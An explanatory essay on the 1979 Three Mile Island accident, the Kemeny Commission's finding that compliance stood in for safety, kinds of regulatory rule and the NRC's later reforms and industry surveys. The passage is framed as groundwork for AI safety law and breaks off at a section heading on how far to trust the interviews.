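# The compliance mentality found after Three Mile Island, the move to risk-informed nuclear regulation, and what both imply for AI safety law

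## The accident, the regulator and the kinds of safety rule

In risk-informed regulation, a regulator uses estimates of accident risk, alongside engineering judgment and safety margins, to decide what to require and how strictly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, developed this approach over several decades to supplement older, fixed requirements. The best-known criticism of how people used those older requirements followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission after its chairman, found that the industry and the NRC had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe. "Compliance mentality" is a short name for that habit, though the Commission itself wrote of a "preoccupation with regulations".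 Legislators now writing AI safety laws face a similar choice between setting fixed requirements and requiring results.

### The accident

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised-water reactor. In this type of reactor, high-pressure water circulates through a closed loop, the primary system, and carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure in the primary system, and a relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

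At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The cause was a mechanical or electrical failure, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did. A shutdown stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, so the core still needs cooling. Backup pumps should have supplied the steam generators, but closed valves blocked both sets, according to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), sent to other plants eight days later. Operators found and opened the valves after about eight minutes, and the delay did little damage by itself.

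The relief valve mattered far more. It had opened as designed when pressure in the primary system rose, and it should have closed once the pressure fell. Instead it stuck open, and cooling water poured out of it as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was shut, and the operators did not know that the plant was having a small loss-of-coolant accident.

Some readings pointed to the leak, including high temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve, but the operators discounted or missed them, and the leak went on for more than two hours. No instrument directly showed the water level in the vessel around the core, because the vessel is always full in normal operation and the designers had seen no need for one. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, which was high. They worried that the pressuriser would fill completely, so they cut back the flow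 of water from the emergency pumps into the primary system. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate because the pressure was so low. With little water coming in and none circulating, the level in the vessel dropped, the top of the core came out of the water, and part of the fuel melted.

Very little radioactivity reached the public. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Anyone at the site boundary would have received less than 100 millirem, which is below a year of natural background radiation there. Studies by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, among others, found negligible effects on health. The reactor never ran again, and workers did not finish removing the fuel until January 1990. *Three Mile Island*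 (Walker, 2004), a history that the NRC sponsored without controlling its conclusions, still ranked the accident as the most important single event in fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

### The regulator and how it licensed a plant

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and gave one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the job of both promoting the industry and regulating it. Growth was slow at first. Walker counts six fairly small private plants in operation by 1962, before a rush of orders in the second half of the decade. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split up the AEC. Its development work went to a new energy agency and later to the Department of Energy, and its licensing and inspection work went to the NRC, which opened in 1975. At the time of the accident, the NRC was four years old and working largely with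 inherited rules.

To build and run a plant, a company first submitted a preliminary design and applied for a construction permit. When the plant was nearly ready, it applied for an operating licence, and the regulator then required assurance that the detailed design and the construction met the criteria on which it had based the permit. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a list of 55 requirements for water-cooled reactors, set the minimum for those criteria. Some of the requirements are easier to check than others. Criterion 17 requires two physically independent transmission lines from the grid, which an inspector can count. Criterion 14 requires that the pipes and vessels holding the coolant have "an extremely low probability of abnormal leakage", but gives no figure for "extremely low" and no method for determining whether a plant meets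 it.

The regulator applied these criteria in a way that engineers call deterministic. This approach began with a list of design-basis accidents, which are those the rules require a plant to withstand. The applicant had to show by calculation that the plant's safety systems would cope with each. For loss of coolant, the listed accidents ranged up to a clean break of the largest pipe in the system, with water escaping from both ends, which is a much larger opening than a relief valve stuck open.

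The calculation also had to assume a failure within the safety systems. Under the single-failure rule, a system passes if it can still do its job after any one of its components fails. Two emergency pumps, each strong enough alone, would pass, but one pump would not. The Atomic Energy Commission counted several failures with one common cause as a single failure. When it adopted the criteria, it acknowledged that systematic faults that disable redundant parts together were among the matters still open. A second set of pumps protects against a chance fault in the first, but it gave no protection at Three Mile Island, where closed valves blocked both sets of backup pumps.

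The third element of the method was a legal class of equipment called "safety-related", which must meet the strictest requirements. In the current federal regulations, the eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions* counts equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it, during and after design-basis events, to keep the coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and hold it there safely, or to prevent or limit accidents that could give people off the site a substantial radiation dose. A part that matters only in an accident missing from the list of design-basis events therefore falls outside the class, however often it fails.

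None of this explicitly considered likelihood. The NRC's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) breaks risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A deterministic analysis addresses the first and third explicitly, but it addresses likelihood only implicitly, through the choice of accidents for the list. According to the NRC's history of its own programmes, that choice was based on experience, test results and expert judgment. Under the criterion for natural disasters, which is typical, designers must consider the worst earthquake or flood in the area's historical record and add a margin, but they need not estimate how often a worse one might occur.

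The method had merits, and the NRC still maintained in 1999 that it had kept the public from undue risk. It forced designers to assume that things would go wrong, and it gave them defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that no single failure would cause a release. But it assessed accidents one at a time and never combined their risks. An engineer could show that a plant passed every case without knowing whether large pipe breaks or small leaks made up most of the danger. The first systematic attempt to quantify these risks for reactors, using probabilistic risk assessment, appeared only in 1975.

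### Four kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern, which can be its planning, its actions or its results.

A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", specifies what the firm must build, do or document. A performance-based, or outcome-based, rule sets a measurable result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the firm to write and follow its own plan for finding and controlling risks. Risk-informed regulation is not on their list because it concerns how a regulator arrives at a requirement, and it can be combined with any of the three.

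The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island can serve as the hazard for all four. The wording and numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of rule | What it might require | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Fit a sensor that shows the valve's true position in the control room, and overhaul the valve every 18 months. | The sensor and the overhaul record |
| Performance-based | The valve must close fully in at least 99 of every 100 tests at operating pressure. The owner chooses the valve and its upkeep. | The test results |
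| Management-based | List the ways in which the valve could stick, write a plan to prevent, detect and correct each, follow the plan, and revise it after any failure. | The plan, and whether staff follow it |
| Risk-informed | Test the valve every three months if a risk estimate and an engineering review together show that it matters much to core damage, and every two years if they do not. | The estimate, the review and the test dates |

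A prescriptive rule is the easiest of these to enforce, but its value depends on how well the regulator has guessed what will go wrong. An owner who installs the sensor has complied even if the valve sticks every month.

The performance-based version directly requires the result that matters, but that result must be measurable. The NRC also requires that missing the target not in itself create an immediate safety concern. A rule that said "do not melt the core" would fail this condition, because the first evidence of a breach would be the accident. The rule must instead measure something that can fail while there is still time to act, such as whether a valve closes when tested.

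Rare failures are a further difficulty. To be 95% confident that a valve sticks no more than once in 100 openings, a regulator would need to see about 300 tests in a row without a failure, because a valve that sticks exactly once in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing that many (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A plant that tests its valve four times a year would take 75 years to run 300 tests, but fifty plants with the same valve could pool their results and finish in 18 months. The NRC accepts that it may be impossible to set objective criteria for some activities, and that a performance-based approach is not feasible in those cases.

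Management-based rules are mostly an answer to that situation. Coglianese and Lazer argue that they work best where firms differ widely and the regulator has trouble monitoring results. Their leading example is food. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry processor to analyse its own production line, identify the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, and monitor and record whether it kept to the limit. Processors do not need approval of the plan in advance, though an inspector can later find it inadequate. The advantage is that the people who know the production line best make the decisions. The danger is that a processor may carefully follow a plan that controls the wrong things, and a regulator who was short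 of information to begin with may not notice.

A risk-informed regulator asks how much the valve matters at a particular plant. Suppose it sticks once in every 100 openings. If it opens five times a year at one plant and once in five years at another, it will stick about once in 20 years at the first and once in 500 years at the second. A deterministic rule would normally treat the two plants alike, while a risk-informed rule could require more of the first or less of the second. The NRC foresaw both uses, removing needless caution and finding places with too little. It refused to base decisions on risk estimates alone, which it calls a "risk-based" approach, because an estimate can leave out accidents that no one has thought of.

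People often confuse "risk-informed" with "performance-based", partly because the NRC tends to join them in one phrase. "Risk-informed" describes how a regulator chooses a requirement, and "performance-based" describes how it words the requirement. A regulator might learn from a risk estimate that stuck valves are a leading cause of core damage and order every plant to install a particular sensor. That requirement would be risk-informed but entirely prescriptive. Or the regulator might set the 99-in-100 test from past experience with valves, without using a risk estimate. The NRC says expressly that a performance-based approach can do without risk estimates, and it added in a later notice on guidelines that activities it could not make risk-informed might still become more performance-based. The NRC (1998) pointed to performance-based features in its existing rules on testing containment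 buildings for leaks, licensing reactor operators and maintenance.

Inspectors still check procedure under a performance-based rule. An inspector first checks whether a pump can do its job, then whether the technician had the right training. If the pump fails, the NRC expects the inspector to examine the owner's methods to find out why.

### The Kemeny Commission

President Jimmy Carter created the Kemeny Commission by executive order in April 1979, two weeks after the accident. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other 11 members included the governor of Arizona, the head of the steelworkers' union, a professor of nuclear engineering and a resident of Middletown, the town nearest the plant. Most of them had no background in nuclear power. The commission and its staff took more than 150 formal depositions and delivered the final report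 on 30 October 1979. Some members attached supplemental views.

The inquiry drew broad conclusions from a narrow base of evidence. It examined one accident at one plant, knowing from the start that the plant had failed. It did not study a well-run plant for comparison, and it took no position on whether the country should continue with nuclear power. It gathered detailed evidence, much of it sworn testimony, on what the operators, the utility, the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC did before and during the accident. It learned about the rest of the industry mainly by studying the NRC, which regulated every other plant too.

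## How to recognise compliance standing in for safety: what the Kemeny Commission found

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island partly blamed the rules themselves for the habit of equating compliance with safety. It wrote that regulations as voluminous and complex as the NRC's could become "a negative factor in nuclear safety". There is much stronger evidence that the habit existed than that the rules helped cause it.

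No inspector can observe an attitude directly, but the Commission's evidence contains five patterns of conduct that someone could have noticed before the accident.

### The standard is met and the result is still bad

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, trained its operators to the NRC's standard. Its candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing examinations and operating tests. But the Commission found that the training had not prepared the operators for the accident and had contributed significantly to its seriousness.

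The NRC required no minimum education for operators and no qualifications for their instructors. Candidates needed only a passing average, so someone could fail the section on emergency procedures and still qualify to run a reactor. In a hypothetical exam with a pass mark of 70, a candidate who scored 90, 90, 85 and 80 in four sections and 40 in emergency procedures would pass with an average of 77.

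The practical training had a similar gap. Babcock & Wilcox, the company that made the reactor, taught the operators on a simulator, but the lessons did not cover accidents with several failures at once. The simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while coolant pressure fell, the combination that misled the operators on 28 March. The operators also had no specific training in the danger of the coolant reaching boiling point in the core, although the utility believed this had happened in an incident a year earlier.

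An inspector can look for this pattern by asking how someone could pass the test and still fail at the job. The same question helps in interpreting the scores. Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, a news story on the Commission's report, took the above-average marks as an indirect accusation that training might be even worse at other plants. That follows only if the examination measured readiness for an accident. A candidate could fail the emergency section and still pass overall, so the examination probably measured readiness badly, in which case the scores reveal little about any plant.

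### A legal category takes the place of judgment

The pipe with the relief valve also had a block valve, which operators could close if the relief valve stuck. At Three Mile Island, neither valve was classified as "safety-related". The Commission found that each was excluded because the pipe also had the other.

Each exemption makes some sense alone. A stuck relief valve does little harm if the block valve works, and the block valve isn't needed if the relief valve works. Together, the exemptions left the plant relying on at least one of the two working, while the rules required nobody to check either. Equipment outside the class did not have to meet the NRC's design criteria, have a backup or even be testable. The NRC did not have to review it before licensing the plant, and its inspectors ordinarily did not look at it afterwards. The class had no precise criteria for membership, and the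 utility made the first decision on each item, subject to the NRC's approval.

Loops of this kind are not hard to find. An inspector can write down why each part is exempt and check whether that reason depends on another exempt part.

The list of design-basis accidents had a similar effect. As early as 1975, the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose and control an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, delayed the requirement by opposing it, partly because the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, which lay beyond what the design rules required. During the Three Mile Island accident, the control room could not display the full range of temperatures that the core sensors could measure, which added to the confusion when operators tried to lower the pressure.

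The NRC's preoccupation with large pipe breaks also misled people about hydrogen. During licensing, the utility and the NRC agreed that after a large break, a significant amount of hydrogen would take weeks to collect in the containment building. The Commission recorded that in the accident, a much smaller leak produced enough hydrogen within 10 hours to burn or explode, and the pressure in the building jumped by 28 pounds per square inch. An earlier risk study had implied that an accident of this kind should be expected.

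The NRC's staff applied another label, "generic", to safety problems that several plants shared. They could then license a plant without solving those problems. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Unit 2 began commercial operation. The staff labelled this a generic issue, and Unit 2 got its licence two years later with the issue still open.

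The Commission objected to sorting equipment by a sharp "either/or definition" and wanted instead a system of priorities that reflected how much each component mattered to the safety of the whole plant.

### Nobody does more than the rules require

Quality assurance is the system of checks, records and reviews a company uses to confirm that its equipment and work are as they should be. Metropolitan Edison had a quality assurance plan that met the NRC's requirements. But the NRC required these checks only for "safety-related" systems, and the utility did not extend them to anything else that mattered. The plan therefore did not cover the relief valve or the condensate polishers, which purify water on its way back to the steam generators and probably started the accident.

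The polishers had caused repeated trouble over the previous 18 months. In November 1978 a mechanic shut down the plant by tripping a switch on their electrical panel, thinking he was turning on a light. The utility put a guard on the switch and did nothing more.

Doing the minimum does not prove that a company confused the minimum with safety. The company may know that the minimum is too little and still decline to pay for more. The Commission found reasons why a utility might do so. Reporting a safety problem could lead to stricter rules, and neither utilities nor manufacturers could be sure who would have to pay. The Commission also suspected that electricity rate-setting and some safety rules had sometimes deterred companies from proposing improvements.

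Cheap improvements, such as labelling pipes and valves, are a better test because cost does not readily explain their absence. The Commission's staff found that the labelling at Three Mile Island was significantly below ordinary industrial standards. Eight hours into the accident, workers spent ten minutes in a high-radiation area looking for three valves and failed to find them.

### The regulator checks records instead of equipment

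Shortly before the accident, the NRC's principal inspector for Unit 2 completed an inspection by examining the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without physically examining any equipment. The Commission treated this as typical. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, had reported in 1978 that NRC inspectors did little independent testing of construction work and relied heavily on utilities' self-evaluations.

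A visit to the control room would have revealed problems with the equipment. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit there. Many instruments were out of calibration, and tags marking equipment as out of service hung across the panel. Operators said one tag covered an indicator light for a valve on the backup water supply to the steam generators. Closed valves blocked that supply on the day of the accident. After the accident, people who entered the containment building of Unit 1, the neighbouring reactor, found boron deposits more than a foot long hanging from neglected valves.

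The plant's own equipment histories for the six months before the accident showed that several items that later figured in it, including the polishers, had a poor maintenance record that nobody had adequately corrected. Someone who read those histories to learn about the equipment could have found the problem. But the inspectors' task was to determine whether the utility was complying with regulations and licence conditions, and many of them found even that hard. In a survey the NRC commissioned in 1978, most inspectors considered their procedures unclear and short of technical guidance. According to the Commission, their manual was so voluminous that many did not understand precisely what they were supposed to do.

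The NRC was also slow to punish the violations it did find. Early in 1979 the General Accounting Office cited cases in which the NRC had merged continuing violations into one, taken too long to impose a fine, or reduced a fine to spare the company financial hardship.

### People report warnings and nobody acts on them

The Commission counted nine times that relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reports at least 11 earlier failures at other plants. Babcock & Wilcox did not tell its customers about the failures or emphasize them in its training.

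The clearest warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was at only 9% of full power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was quite possible, perhaps probable, that the core would have been left uncovered by water.

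Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for the Commission on the organisational side of the accident, traced the engineers' proposal that the company warn its customers. The proposal went to the customer service division because the new instructions risked filling the pressuriser completely, which would interrupt a plant's operation. Karrasch, a manager there, said he had passed it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Months later another employee asked him about it at a water cooler. Karrasch replied in passing that there was no problem, and the employee was left wondering whether he meant the full pressuriser or the uncovered core. The company sent the warning out quickly after Three Mile Island.

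Warnings within the NRC were no more effective. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. An inspector there spent about five months trying to get colleagues to look into the operators' actions at Davis-Besse, then went directly to two of the NRC's commissioners. They met him a week before the accident and thought the matter worth pursuing. An NRC publication described the Davis-Besse incident under the heading "valve malfunction", and the Kemeny Commission noted that it did not mention that the operators had interrupted the emergency water.

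Much of this is ordinary bad communication, but it bears on compliance because people had largely done the reporting that the rules required. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, by Perrow's figure, and the NRC had no systematic way to check them for patterns. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants. Their summaries could take several months to reach the training department and then wait there for several more. The department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants.

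A later lawsuit showed how little the NRC was required to tell plants. Metropolitan Edison sued the agency for $4 billion for failing to warn it about the incident at Davis-Besse. According to Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, the NRC had listed the incident in a routine monthly report to all plants, and the court held that the agency had discretion over how much information to give. Devanney, who advocates nuclear power and wants to abolish the NRC, considers the ruling absurd. The case suggests a test for inspectors, who could pick one past warning and trace whether it reached someone who made a change in response.

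### Whether the rules caused the habit

The Commission argued that "a vast body of regulations" tends to narrow an industry's attention to compliance. Its report offers two plausible reasons. Complex rules take immense effort to satisfy, which leaves engineers less time for other dangers. People can also read a category such as "safety-related" as permission to neglect whatever lies outside it.

The two exempt valves are good evidence that the category had this effect. The best evidence for crowding out is the delayed warning at Babcock & Wilcox. Karrasch denied that communication had failed and insisted that the matter was simply a low priority. He listed more urgent work and, as Perrow read his testimony, implied that new NRC safety standards had forced that work on his office. If so, rules meant to make reactors safer helped delay a warning that could have prevented the accident. But this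 is a single case that rests on an implication, and Karrasch had an obvious interest in the explanation.

The theory that the rules absorbed attention fits Metropolitan Edison's own conduct less well, because the utility neglected the rules too. It had no plan for the reviews its procedures were supposed to receive every two years, and it had not scheduled required inspections of stored equipment. Its event reports to the NRC repeatedly omitted information. btw.media also notes a later corporate criminal plea over the reporting of leak tests before the accident.

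Some of these breaches fit the Commission's view. In 1978 the utility changed the test procedure for valves on the backup water supply, and nobody realised that the change violated the plant's technical specifications. People do make such mistakes when rules are hard to follow. But weak management would explain the company's failure to inspect its own stores without any theory about complex rules, and it could explain much of the rest.

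NRC investigators concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss-of-coolant accident. The Commission replied that for more than two hours the operators did not recognise that they were losing coolant, and so did not consider the procedure relevant. The procedures were also inconsistent and misleading about the loss of coolant. For instance, the one for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the plant would keep losing coolant unless someone closed the block valve.

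This reply is convincing as an account of the morning of 28 March, because an operator has to identify an accident before choosing the procedure for it. Devanney adds that the investigators blamed a "mindset" about overfilling the cooling system without acknowledging that the operators had learned it in NRC-approved training. The Commission had likewise found that the operators "were conditioned" to keep the pressuriser at a specified level. To do so, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, the most damaging action of the day, which on this view came from following their training too closely.

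The NRC's experts were not sure of the right procedure themselves. On 5 April 1979 the NRC required plants of this design to keep at least two main coolant pumps running if the pumps were on when the emergency water started. On 26 July it told them to shut the pumps down instead. In August its investigators listed the operators' delay in shutting down the pumps as a possible violation.

The reply does not cover one earlier breach. The utility's procedures required staff to close the block valve whenever the pipe beyond the relief valve was hotter than 130°F. The temperature had been well above that for weeks, yet the block valve was still open on the day of the accident. Staff needed only a temperature reading to follow this rule, not a diagnosis. Compliance would have made the plant safer, because with the block valve closed, water could not have poured out through the relief valve when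 it stuck open. Perrow notes that the long-standing leak had also made the temperature readings an unreliable guide, which helps explain why the operators discounted them.

For an inspector, the lack of a comparison group may be the most serious limitation. Every American plant worked under the NRC's rules, so the rules alone cannot explain why the accident happened at this one. No one counted how often the five patterns appeared at plants that ran well. Suppose 80% of plants heading for a serious accident rely on paper inspections, and 70% of the others do too. Finding paper inspections would then multiply the odds of an accident by only 80/70, or about 1.14. If the second figure were 10%, the factor would be 8. These numbers are invented, and the inquiry offers no way to choose between 70% and 10%.

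The Commission wanted the regulator to set strict standards and the industry to police itself as well. Many of its criticisms were of rules that required too little, such as the lack of minimum education for operators and the narrow scope of quality assurance. It also criticised the NRC for seldom applying new standards to existing plants. Unit 2 was exempt from a newer review standard because it had received its construction permit before September 1975. That standard would probably have led to earlier sealing of the containment building, though the delay had little effect on the release of radioactivity. The Commission's complaint about the volume of rules is compatible with its demand for strict ones if the trouble lay in what the rules covered and in people treating them as sufficient. The Commission found that the NRC had no overall system for measuring and improving the quality of its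 regulations, so the agency was badly placed to notice either fault.

Devanney thinks the remedy contradicted the diagnosis, because the inquiries criticised a mass of rules and then recommended more procedures and paperwork. His criticism also covers the Rogovin report of 1980, which came from a second inquiry that the NRC funded but set up to give something like an outsider's view. That report warned that such an accident could happen again without basic changes in the industry and its regulation. Its agreement with the Kemeny Commission gives the diagnosis some support, but both inquiries started from the same accident, so their agreement does little to show how common the problem was elsewhere.

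Uncertainty about responsibility may also explain the habit. In its published lessons from the accident, the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, held that a plant's management is responsible for operating it, not any regulator. The industry and its regulators had never directly addressed who was fundamentally responsible for safety at Three Mile Island. If managers believe that the regulator decides what is safe, it is natural for them to stop at its requirements, whether the rules are long or short. The NRC rejected this view of its role when Metropolitan Edison claimed damages, answering that it did not certify a company's designs and procedures as adequate to protect the company's own equipment or operations. Devanney takes this as an admission that the NRC was not responsible for safety, but that goes too far, because the statement concerns the owner's property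 and not the public.

### Whether better attitudes would have been enough

The Commission called the fundamental problems "people-related", and believed the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. By "people" it meant the organisations that built, ran and regulated the plant as well as the individuals in them. Perrow rejected the idea that the accident was preventable. He called it a "normal accident", one that a system is bound to have sooner or later because of how it is built. Such systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, and "tightly coupled", so a disturbance in one part spreads to others before anyone understands it.

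His argument is persuasive largely because there are so many possible combinations. Operators testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they expected to find one or two out of position at times for no good reason. Among 1,000 valves there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Most are harmless, but nobody can study them all, and a training course can cover only a tiny fraction. Designers and trainers therefore concentrate on accidents with one main cause, and operators faced with something new try to fit it to a case they know.

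Perrow thought that the Commission had blamed everyone, "but most particularly the operators". He argued that cutting back the emergency water was an error only in hindsight. The readings available at the time did not show that the core was short of water, and experts at Babcock & Wilcox had delayed the warning for months because they too feared filling the pressuriser. He also pointed out that operators at another plant followed the new instructions some months later, with dangerous results, and the instructions then went back to something closer to the old ones.

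Perrow took a similar view of the warnings, arguing that the important report stands out among thousands after an accident because investigators know what to look for. This is a fair caution for any inspector who expects to spot the one memo that matters. It is less persuasive about Three Mile Island, because nearly the same sequence had already happened at Davis-Besse. An engineer at the manufacturer, another at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, and people inside the NRC had all identified the danger before the accident. Some later safety researchers have rejected Perrow's reading on similar grounds and attribute the accident to management failures, particularly in passing on information.

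His theory may still hold for accidents that have no such precedent. A plant free of all five patterns could still have a combination of failures that no one has imagined. More zeal about safety would then help the operators only if they also had enough time to respond and instruments that showed what was happening.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, made a related objection to the phrase "people-related". He argued that engineers who study how people use machines do not draw such a sharp line between human and equipment problems, since some machines place an unrealistic burden on their operators. The Commission's own findings support this. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel.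 The alarm printer fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed.

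## What was tried first: more rules, and inspection by the industry itself

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island said the industry should police itself as well as be strictly regulated, because "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". Soon the NRC issued a long list of new requirements, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from some plants to evaluate others.

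### The action plan

The NRC set out its response in an action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980. That November, NUREG-0737 listed the items plants had to carry out. The plan also covered the agency itself. The NRC's *Task V.F Organization and Management* lists proposals to put all monitoring of operating reactors in one office, to reorganise inspection, and to give the study of human performance the same standing as safety equipment. The NRC later kept a table that sorts the plan's items into those NUREG-0737 made mandatory, those that led to some other rule or standard, those that changed nothing, and those the staff dropped.

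The new requirements for utilities fell into four main groups. Thomas Murley, then head of the NRC's reactor office, listed them in *Briefing on Regulatory Impact Survey Regulations* (1990), the agency's transcript of a public meeting. They were improvements to equipment and instruments, operators' training and qualifications, emergency procedures, and emergency planning outside the plant. These matched many of the gaps at Three Mile Island. Murley gave no total, but he spoke of "a large number of generic requirements", meaning ones that applied to many plants at once, and said the NRC had caused utilities to spend billions of dollars.

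By the spring of 1981 there was concern that the NRC was overloading the industry. From April to July, senior NRC managers led by James O'Reilly, who ran one of the agency's regional offices, surveyed utility staff at headquarters and at the plants. The NRC published the results that August as NUREG-0839. The managers concluded that "the pace and nature of regulatory actions have created a potential safety problem", and that the problem deserved further evaluation.

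NUMARC (1991), an industry body that every nuclear utility belonged to, later highlighted some of the complaints. Utilities had told the managers that requirements were poorly integrated and kept changing while companies were spending money to meet them, and that the NRC looked like "an uncontrolled organization".

Such complaints cannot prove that the extra work made any plant less safe, but Nichols and Wildavsky's *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) describes two ways it could have. One is that it took up people's time, including the regulator's. After the accident, the NRC moved inspectors away from routine work. Its officials admitted to a House committee that they had completed only about 30% of the required inspections, and Nichols and Wildavsky suspect that this contributed to a leak at the Indian Point plant in New York in 1982.

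The other is physical interference between safety measures. To protect pipes from earthquakes, plants anchored them with devices called snubbers. An NRC inspector told Nichols and Wildavsky that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. Snubbers can fail, and they get in the way of people inspecting the pipes. They also stiffen the piping, which adds stress every time the plant heats up or cools down, and that happens much more often than earthquakes. Tests can also do harm. Repeatedly starting an emergency diesel generator, for example, may make it less dependable.

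These examples do not show that the post-accident requirements did more harm than good. Murley said the NRC's staff believed that the requirements, though excessive in some cases, had greatly improved safety. Settling the question would have required adding up the requirements' effects across a whole plant, and Nichols and Wildavsky acknowledged that no available method could do this with certainty.

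The NRC responded to the 1981 survey by adopting a rule restricting "backfits" (new requirements for existing plants) and setting up a committee to screen requirements before they were issued. The agency knew little about what the requirements cost. When a commissioner asked in 1982, Dircks, the agency's senior staff official, knew of no NRC survey of the costs. In *Information on Extent and Cost of Backfitting* (1982), he could offer only the 1981 survey and an outside report whose estimate came from conversations with plant managers and others in the industry.

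### A rating for management

On 9 June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, lost all water supply to its steam generators. Both generators dried out within about 13 minutes. Murley called the operators' work to restore the supply "almost heroic", and thought the core had been within about half an hour of losing the water that covered it. He remembered being dismayed that this could happen six years after Three Mile Island, when billions of dollars had been spent.

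The NRC's staff decided that they had paid too little attention to how companies ran and maintained their plants. People who knew Davis-Besse said afterwards that there had been warning signs. Its maintenance was poor, and the NRC had spent years discussing the weak design of its backup water system. The NRC had also rated the plant poorly before the event, in a system called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), so the criticism was not only hindsight.

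Under SALP, NRC staff periodically reviewed each plant and graded its performance in several areas from 1, the best, to 3. The grades reflected the staff's judgment of how well a company managed safety, not just whether it had broken rules. After 1985 the NRC made these reviews more critical and sent more teams of inspectors to look for weak management. Its senior officials also began meeting to share information and keep a watch list of problem plants. At one point in 1986 and 1987, nine plants were idle because the NRC did not think they performed well enough.

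SALP was a serious attempt to look past compliance, but it also gave utilities new public grades to aim for. State officials who set electricity prices, investors and the press all used these grades in ways the NRC had not intended.

### What utilities told the NRC in 1989

Industry complaints grew, and in the autumn of 1989 the NRC repeated its 1981 exercise. *NRC Senior Management Survey of the Impact of NRC Activities* (Taylor, 1989) had proposed visits to 15 utilities, but teams of five or six senior NRC managers visited 13, across all five NRC regions, for one day each. At most utilities the team met five groups, from reactor operators up to top executives, for about an hour and a half each. The NRC managers promised confidentiality, let people raise what they liked, and asked questions mainly to clarify points or get examples.

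*Industry perceptions of the impact of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Davis and Pederson, 1990), the draft report known as NUREG-1395, identified two themes. Utilities gave in to NRC requests to avoid poor SALP grades, even when a request took significant resources and, in their view, did little for safety. They also believed that their plants, "though not unsafe", would run more reliably and might even be safer if the NRC took up less of their staff and money and they had more freedom to set their own priorities.

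Many utilities treated even an inspector's comment or an advisory letter as nearly binding, because they did not want to seem unresponsive. Some said inspectors threatened them with a poor grade if they did not do what the inspectors wanted. All 13 utilities objected that the NRC was using SALP to obtain better performance. A regulator can reasonably want better performance, but a company that complies with every request for fear of a poor grade has stopped deciding for itself what is dangerous. This is close to the habit the President's Commission had found in 1979, except that inspectors' wishes had taken the place of written rules.

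The way states set electricity prices added to the problem. Several utilities said state officials were more willing to let them recover money spent on a specific rule than money spent on a general requirement, which was one reason some of them wanted the NRC to put everything into formal rules. A company in that position has a financial reason to do what the rules say and no more, whatever its managers think about safety.

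Utilities also reported an improvement in the retesting of licensed operators. Under the old system, they had trained operators first to pass the examination and then again to run the plant. Many said that a single course now served both purposes, though the NRC kept revising its guidance at short notice.

The inspections were a burden mainly because they tied up key staff. According to figures discussed at the 1990 briefing, the average plant received 4.6 team inspections a year, each involving 6.7 inspectors for about ten days. Two utilities said they assigned about three key people to each inspector. If that was typical, a plant gave up roughly 920 working days a year (4.6 × 6.7 × 3 × 10), or about four full-time jobs. A plant with hundreds of workers can spare four, but it may struggle to do without about 20 of its most knowledgeable people for ten days, particularly when a reactor is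 shut down for repairs.

### How far to trust the interviews

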